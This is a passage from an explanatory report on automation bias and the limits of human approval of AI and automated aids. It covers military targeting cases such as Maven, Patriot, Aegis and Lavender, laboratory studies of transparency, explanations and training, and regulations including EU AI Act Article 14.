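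The Pentagon has not released its own findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand over its findings. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that there was still no official explanation of the strike in late November.

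### Patriot and Aegis

Human approval failed to stop machine errors long before Maven. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

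Patriot can fire automatically unless an operator stops it, but in some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved the attack on a wrongly identified track. This approval gave almost no protection because it relied on the same wrong classification. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

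The opposite error occurred with the US Navy's similar Aegis system. The Navy trained its crews to make more of the decisions themselves and to doubt the equipment. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. Their false report was used to justify the decision to fire. People can therefore give an error more weight as it passes up to a commander, even when the machine was right.

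### Is human approval only nominal?

The argument that approval means little at high tempo also draws on reporting from Gaza. According to Keating, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets. The magazine also reported evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If reviewers approved everything, up to 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked would have become targets by mistake.

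The Israeli military disputed this account in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about what Lavender does, but mostly about how carefully people checked its output. A rule requiring analysts to examine each target does not show that they did so carefully. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many wrong names they rejected would help settle the disagreement.

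Keating contrasts such cases with that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed the computer's warning was false. Petrov knew the warning came from a machine, whereas the forces preparing to board the Chinese ship had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, so they had less reason to question it.

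One argument for faster systems is that people also make such mistakes without them, as the Vincennes crew did. Kahn, who co-wrote the CSET study, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that just placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that more human control can make things worse. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, for example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer is more reliable than they are.

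The Minab strike is another argument for fusion. Evidence that the site had become a school already existed, in a system that the targeting database could not access. A system that combined the two could have shown the contradiction faster than a person searching each database, and could have prevented the strike. The 2019 note would have helped only if it had appeared beside the old classification, with both dates visible, and someone had had time to act on it.

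The carrier example is less helpful for targeting because launches are nearly the same each time and everyone on deck sees at once whether one worked. A strike on a wrongly classified building can look like a success on the display, and the people who approved it may not learn of the error for months, if ever. This makes it much harder to show that a targeting system is reliable enough to justify quick approval.

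Speed also changes how many decisions people make. Suppose that a staff without the system approves 100 targets and 3% are wrong, while a staff with it approves 1,000 and 1% are wrong. Each decision is a third as likely to be wrong, but the number of wrong targets rises from three to ten. Faster fusion therefore reduces the number of wrong targets only if commanders use some of the time it saves to check targets.

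## Designs, training and rules against over-reliance

An operator with time to check an aid's output still has to know what to check. Researchers have tested displays, procedures and training meant to help with this, mostly in experiments lasting a few hours or less, often with students. Regulators have begun to require some of these measures.

### Showing when the aid is unreliable

An aid can display a confidence level for each output, or warn that its sensors are degraded, so that operators know when to use their own judgement. In the earlier example, a camera system's labels were right 95% of the time on clear nights but 60% on the one night in seven when it rained, or 90% overall. If a warning leads the officer to ignore the labels in rain, and the officer is right 80% of the time without them, overall accuracy rises to 93%. If rain also lowers the officer's own accuracy to 60%, the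 warning does not improve overall accuracy.

A warning that an aid may be unreliable helps by itself only if the operator's judgement is better than the aid's in those conditions, which may explain why experiments disagree. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots made decisions about in-flight icing. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve their accuracy by rejecting all of it, as some reported doing.

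The 2024 paper's own experiment tested a harder case. In a two-hour session, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (60%). Overall, these labels made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students rejected more of the "somewhat confident" advice, both right and wrong. Because there were only two options, rejecting this advice without checking it would be right only 40% of the time.

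Confidence labels also have drawbacks. Students decided more slowly and reported a higher workload when the software showed lower confidence, and they caught fewer of its errors when it showed high confidence. If a detector's confidence scores are too high in fog, showing them could therefore do more harm than hiding them. A warning of degraded sensors must also be easy to notice, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla about removing the chime from its alert.

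### Displays of what the system perceives, intends and expects

A transparent display shows how the aid sees the situation and what it is about to do. A common guide to designing one is a model that Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues published in 2014. It has three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's. A collision-avoidance system on a ship might show these things:

- Goals and current actions: "Turning 20 degrees to starboard to avoid vessel 4."
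- Reasoning: "Vessel 4 is crossing from starboard and will pass within 100 m. Vessel 5 is at anchor."
- Expected results: "After the turn, vessel 4 will pass half a mile away at 02:16."

An officer who sees that vessel 5 has started to move can now tell that the plan is based on a mistake. In slides about such displays, van de Merwe (2023), a researcher at the Norwegian classification society DNV, uses four similar layers: the detected objects, the risk picture, the planned actions and their execution.

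In the most relevant test for ships, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, with four different amounts of information. More information improved their awareness without adding to their workload, and it kept complex traffic from reducing their understanding of the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when it displayed its reasoning, and the researchers advised caution in time-critical uses. The reported measures do not show how many of the system's wrong turns the navigators would have stopped.

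In half of the missions in the experiment with students, a more detailed display showed how the software had calculated its recommendation. If the software had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from that vehicle's graph. With this display, students worked faster and accepted more of the correct recommendations, so under-reliance fell. But they did not reject more of the wrong ones, even though the error was visible on the screen, so over-reliance did not fall.

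Detailed displays can even reduce awareness. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They did four computer tasks at once: watching for lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Automation took over some of this work. In half of the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and why it acted.

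The extra information raised the aviators' workload, and they understood and anticipated the situation better without it. Vogl and colleagues had expected it to lower workload and improve awareness. The result was surprising because *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review by some of the same researchers (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), had called transparency crucial.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the navigators and students had one task, which included the display, while the aviators had to look away from one of four tasks to read it. An officer on a busy bridge is in a situation more like the aviators'. The amount of detail also matters. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies in which information about an aid's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more sometimes made it worse.

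Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default and showing it on request or in particular phases of a flight. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose the level of detail made them no more accurate than a fixed level did, though it might still spare them effort. The National Academies point out that transparency helps only when the operator is already paying attention to the system, so it cannot alert an officer who is doing paperwork when the camera fails.

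Transparent displays may be more useful for learning how an aid tends to behave than for catching a single error. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Controllers noticed that Hawk was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, only a mile every five minutes, and concluded that it was too cautious in such cases. Knowing this can help a controller judge Hawk's later decisions, but the sessions collected comments and did not test whether controllers relied on the agents more appropriately.

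### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave online participants AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. One reason may be that an explanation for a wrong answer can look as good as one for a right answer. If a ship's detector labels a fishing boat "buoy" and highlights the pixels behind the label, the officer learns little from the highlighting about whether the label is correct.

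An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer quicker to check. Suppose the advice is right with probability $p$, accepting a wrong answer does harm $L$, and a check costs $c$ and always reveals an error. Checking is then worthwhile when:

$$(1-p)L>c$$

If the advice is wrong 5% of the time and an error wastes ten minutes of work, checking the advice is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds. An explanation that cuts the checking time from a minute to ten seconds would therefore make checking worthwhile.

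Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 online participants who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Anyone can follow a marked path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, an officer at sea can check some advice, such as "buoy: position unchanged for six minutes", against the radar. A radiologist has no equally quick way to check a rating of "probably cancer", so an explanation may only make the rating more convincing.

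### A first judgement before the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One group had to choose an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Taken together, these methods led participants to accept wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation.

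Participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the methods also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the group that benefited less is also more likely to over-rely on AI.

A first judgement also takes time. If an officer needs 20 seconds to classify an object and the camera system labels 40 objects an hour, judging each one first would take more than 13 minutes of every hour and cancel the time that a cue saves. The method therefore suits a few important decisions, such as whether to turn for another vessel, better than a constant stream of labelled objects. Comparing the first and final answers also shows how often the operator changed a right answer to a wrong one.

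Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related tools. "Reflection machines" would prompt operators to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters" would give them reasons to doubt the aid. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and do not test them. An operator who sees the same prompt hundreds of times may well learn to dismiss it, as people do with repeated false alarms.

### Automating information instead of decisions

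Designers can also limit what the aid does. The National Academies concluded that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand events, especially by combining large amounts of data from different sources. AI that recommends decisions can bias the operator. A system that does a whole job, from gathering data to acting on them, carries the greatest risk. The committee also warned that people are more aware with partial automation than with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

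This advice rests largely on the laboratory experiments described earlier, most of which used students. It is also limited, because information aids are safer only if the operator can find out where the information came from. A chatbot was behind the false report about the Chinese ship even though it only supplied information and officers made every decision themselves.

Leaving the decision to a person causes delay, which is sometimes unacceptable. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, even if the pilot has lost consciousness and cannot respond to a recommendation. According to the National Academies, the system has been credited with saving multiple lives, although it may also encourage complacency.

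### Shifting tasks back to the operator

An aid's share of the work can change during the day. In adaptive automation, the system controls when it takes over a task or hands it back, while in adaptable automation the operator controls this. For example, a ship's bridge system might track every vessel in a crowded strait, then leave the officer to plot the only other vessel in sight once the ship reaches open water.

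Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the effect of temporarily returning an automated task to a person in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants flew a simulator in three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. All were poor at noticing its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. Temporarily returning the task is one of the few measures shown to improve the detection of an aid's failures, but the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasts for a four-hour watch or for years.

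In the Army experiment, the automation either took over a task automatically or suggested that the aviator hand it over. Aviators understood the situation better when they decided whether to hand over a task, and this was the largest effect on awareness. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching tasks it was already doing. The best results came from voluntary handovers without the extra information on the display.

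The National Academies cite a 2021 review that also generally favoured letting the operator decide, though it drew on few studies. But an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator decide in ordinary conditions and keep automatic takeovers for emergencies, but researchers have not yet established the best mix.

### Estimating awareness from physiological signals

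An adaptive system would ideally detect when the operator has lost track of the situation. A driver monitoring system estimates this roughly from where the driver looks. Researchers have tried to improve the estimate with signals from the brain, heart, skin, breathing and eyes.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, fitted 31 participants with six kinds of sensor during a single 24-minute aircraft simulation. The simulation stopped 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions about the situation. The researchers then used the signals to predict each score, and measured success with:

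$$Q^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y$ is the actual score, $\hat y$ is the model's predicted score on data it was not trained on, and $\bar y$ is the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Type of awareness | $Q^2$ | Reduction in typical error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 7% |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | None |
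| Projection | 0.26 | 14% |
| Total score | 0.36 | 20% |

The last column is $1-\sqrt{1-Q^2}$. If scores typically differ from the average by three questions out of 18, the best model's predictions would still typically be off by 2.4 questions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels, because models trained on shuffled scores did worse. For comprehension, however, the predictions are no better than guesses. An aid that took over whenever such a model predicted low awareness would interrupt many operators who understood the situation.

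The sensors are also a burden, because few officers would wear the electrodes on the head and chest, the belt and the special glasses for a whole watch. Smith and colleagues found that a smaller set could work about as well, and that brain activity and eye movements were the most useful signals. Vogl and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to base decisions about automation on such noisy signals, so their experiment used a computer model of how demanding each combination of tasks was.

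Conklin and colleagues propose a submarine system that estimates workload without body sensors. It would treat workload as high when, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 contacts or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. This would be much easier to install than a system that uses body sensors, but it estimates how busy the crew is, not what the crew knows. Conklin and colleagues call the link between such data and the quality of human review a hypothesis that still needs testing.

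### Training with the aid's failures

Telling people that an aid can fail reduces complacency less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told one group that the aid might be wrong and exposed the other to some of its failures during training. The second group later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, although not all of it. Exposure to failures reduced complacency but did not reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

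A simulator can reproduce failures safely and at modest cost. Trainers have to choose which failures to include, because an officer who has practised spotting wrong labels may be no better at noticing a boat with no box around it. Seeing too many failures in training could also lead an officer to reject good advice later, so trainees need to learn roughly how often the aid fails and in what conditions.

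### Inserted test items

Airports continue this kind of practice during ordinary work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that the weapon was artificial. Screeners get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and targets seem less rare. In the earlier example, the aid left 941 bags unmarked, only one of which contained a weapon. If the software added ten artificial weapons to those bags, the screener would encounter one target in every 86.

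The best experimental support for using inserted images comes from the laboratory work described earlier, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. The effect on detection of real weapons is hard to measure, because they are very rare and nobody counts the ones that get through. Inserted images also give only a rough measure of one person's performance. If a screener finds 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 58% to 92%.

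An exercise can test over-reliance on an aid only if the aid leaves some of the inserted weapons unmarked. If it marks them all, screeners learn to look at the marks. A ship's crew could be tested the same way on recorded video, but inserting a false vessel into a live navigation display would be dangerous because the officer might turn to avoid it.

### Regular work without the aid

Practicing without the aid is the obvious way to counter the loss of skill described earlier. The National Academies cite evidence that periods of manual control help people retain their skills. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Little is known about how much practice is enough.

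Practice has a cost when the aid really does improve performance. In the earlier example, officers found 86% of small boats with the camera and 70% without it, but only 60% without it after a year of constant use. Suppose that turning the camera off for one watch in ten fully preserves the skill. Officers then find 84.4% of boats over all the watches when the camera is available. The practice finds more boats overall only if:

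$$0.844a+0.70(1-a)>0.86a+0.60(1-a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a<0.86$$

Here $a$ is the share of boats that appear while the camera can work. If $a$ is above 0.86, turning the camera off for practice loses more detections than the preserved skill gains. The shipowner can avoid most of this loss by holding the practice in a simulator, or by having a second officer watch the camera's screen while the first keeps watch without it.

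### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

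These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as some kinds of face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Article 14 does not directly govern most of the operators discussed here, because the Act excludes military systems and, as adopted, leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment to their own laws. The EU must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

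For cars, the main international rule is UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024 and covers systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so the regulation would not have applied to the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024, which gives non-binding guidance on systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

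The 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea require ships to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other suitable means. They also forbid assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar. Most commercial ships must also carry a bridge alarm that sounds if the officer on watch does not respond at set intervals. The International Maritime Organization plans a code for autonomous ships that would be voluntary at first and mandatory from 2032.

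The main US military rule is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because it deals with weapons, it offers little specific guidance on software such as Maven that prepares information for a human decision.

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What this does not establish |
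|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Whether there is a way to override or stop the system; whether two people separately confirmed a remote biometric match, with some exceptions | Whether overseers recognise wrong outputs |
| UN Regulation 171 | Whether warnings about hands and eyes come within the time limits, and whether the system locks out a driver who repeatedly ignores them | Whether a driver looking at the road realises that the car will not brake |
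| EASA guidance | Whether the developer has defined the system's operating conditions, and whether the system detects when it is outside them and tells the user | Whether the user notices and responds in time |
| Bridge alarm | Whether it activates after 3 to 12 minutes without a response, then calls another officer | Whether the officer looked out of the window |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and shows its status clearly to trained operators | Whether a commander has enough time to examine a target |

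Requirements for equipment are the easiest to check. For example, a technician can time a driver's warning with a stopwatch. It is harder to check whether a user remains "aware" of automation bias, because nobody can determine that by inspecting the screen.

### Why naming an overseer is not enough

A rule can make a person responsible for checking an aid without making the check possible. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that supervisors need a working understanding of the system's current state, likely next actions and limits. They also need enough awareness of the situation, the authority and time to intervene, and a manageable number of things to supervise. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have had far too little time to examine the first day's targets in Iran.

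In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The requirement can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the person who approved them. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

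Human oversight can still help. The officials who cancelled the false gun alert at Kenwood High School could see the images and had the authority to overrule the system. Without an assigned reviewer, nobody would have cancelled the alert.

Rules could follow Green's proposal by requiring organisations to report a measured result. An organisation could plant wrong outputs in a simulator or in recorded work and report how many its operators catch. Catching 29 out of 29 would show, with 95% confidence, that operators catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. If they missed any, the organisation would need a longer test to show the same.

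The planted errors would have to resemble the aid's real errors, including the subtle ones. In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that they needed knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. A company that planted only wrong digits could report good oversight while most of the serious errors got through. The company would also have to run the test under a normal workload, since an officer who labels 29 objects correctly in a quiet room may not do so while answering the radio.
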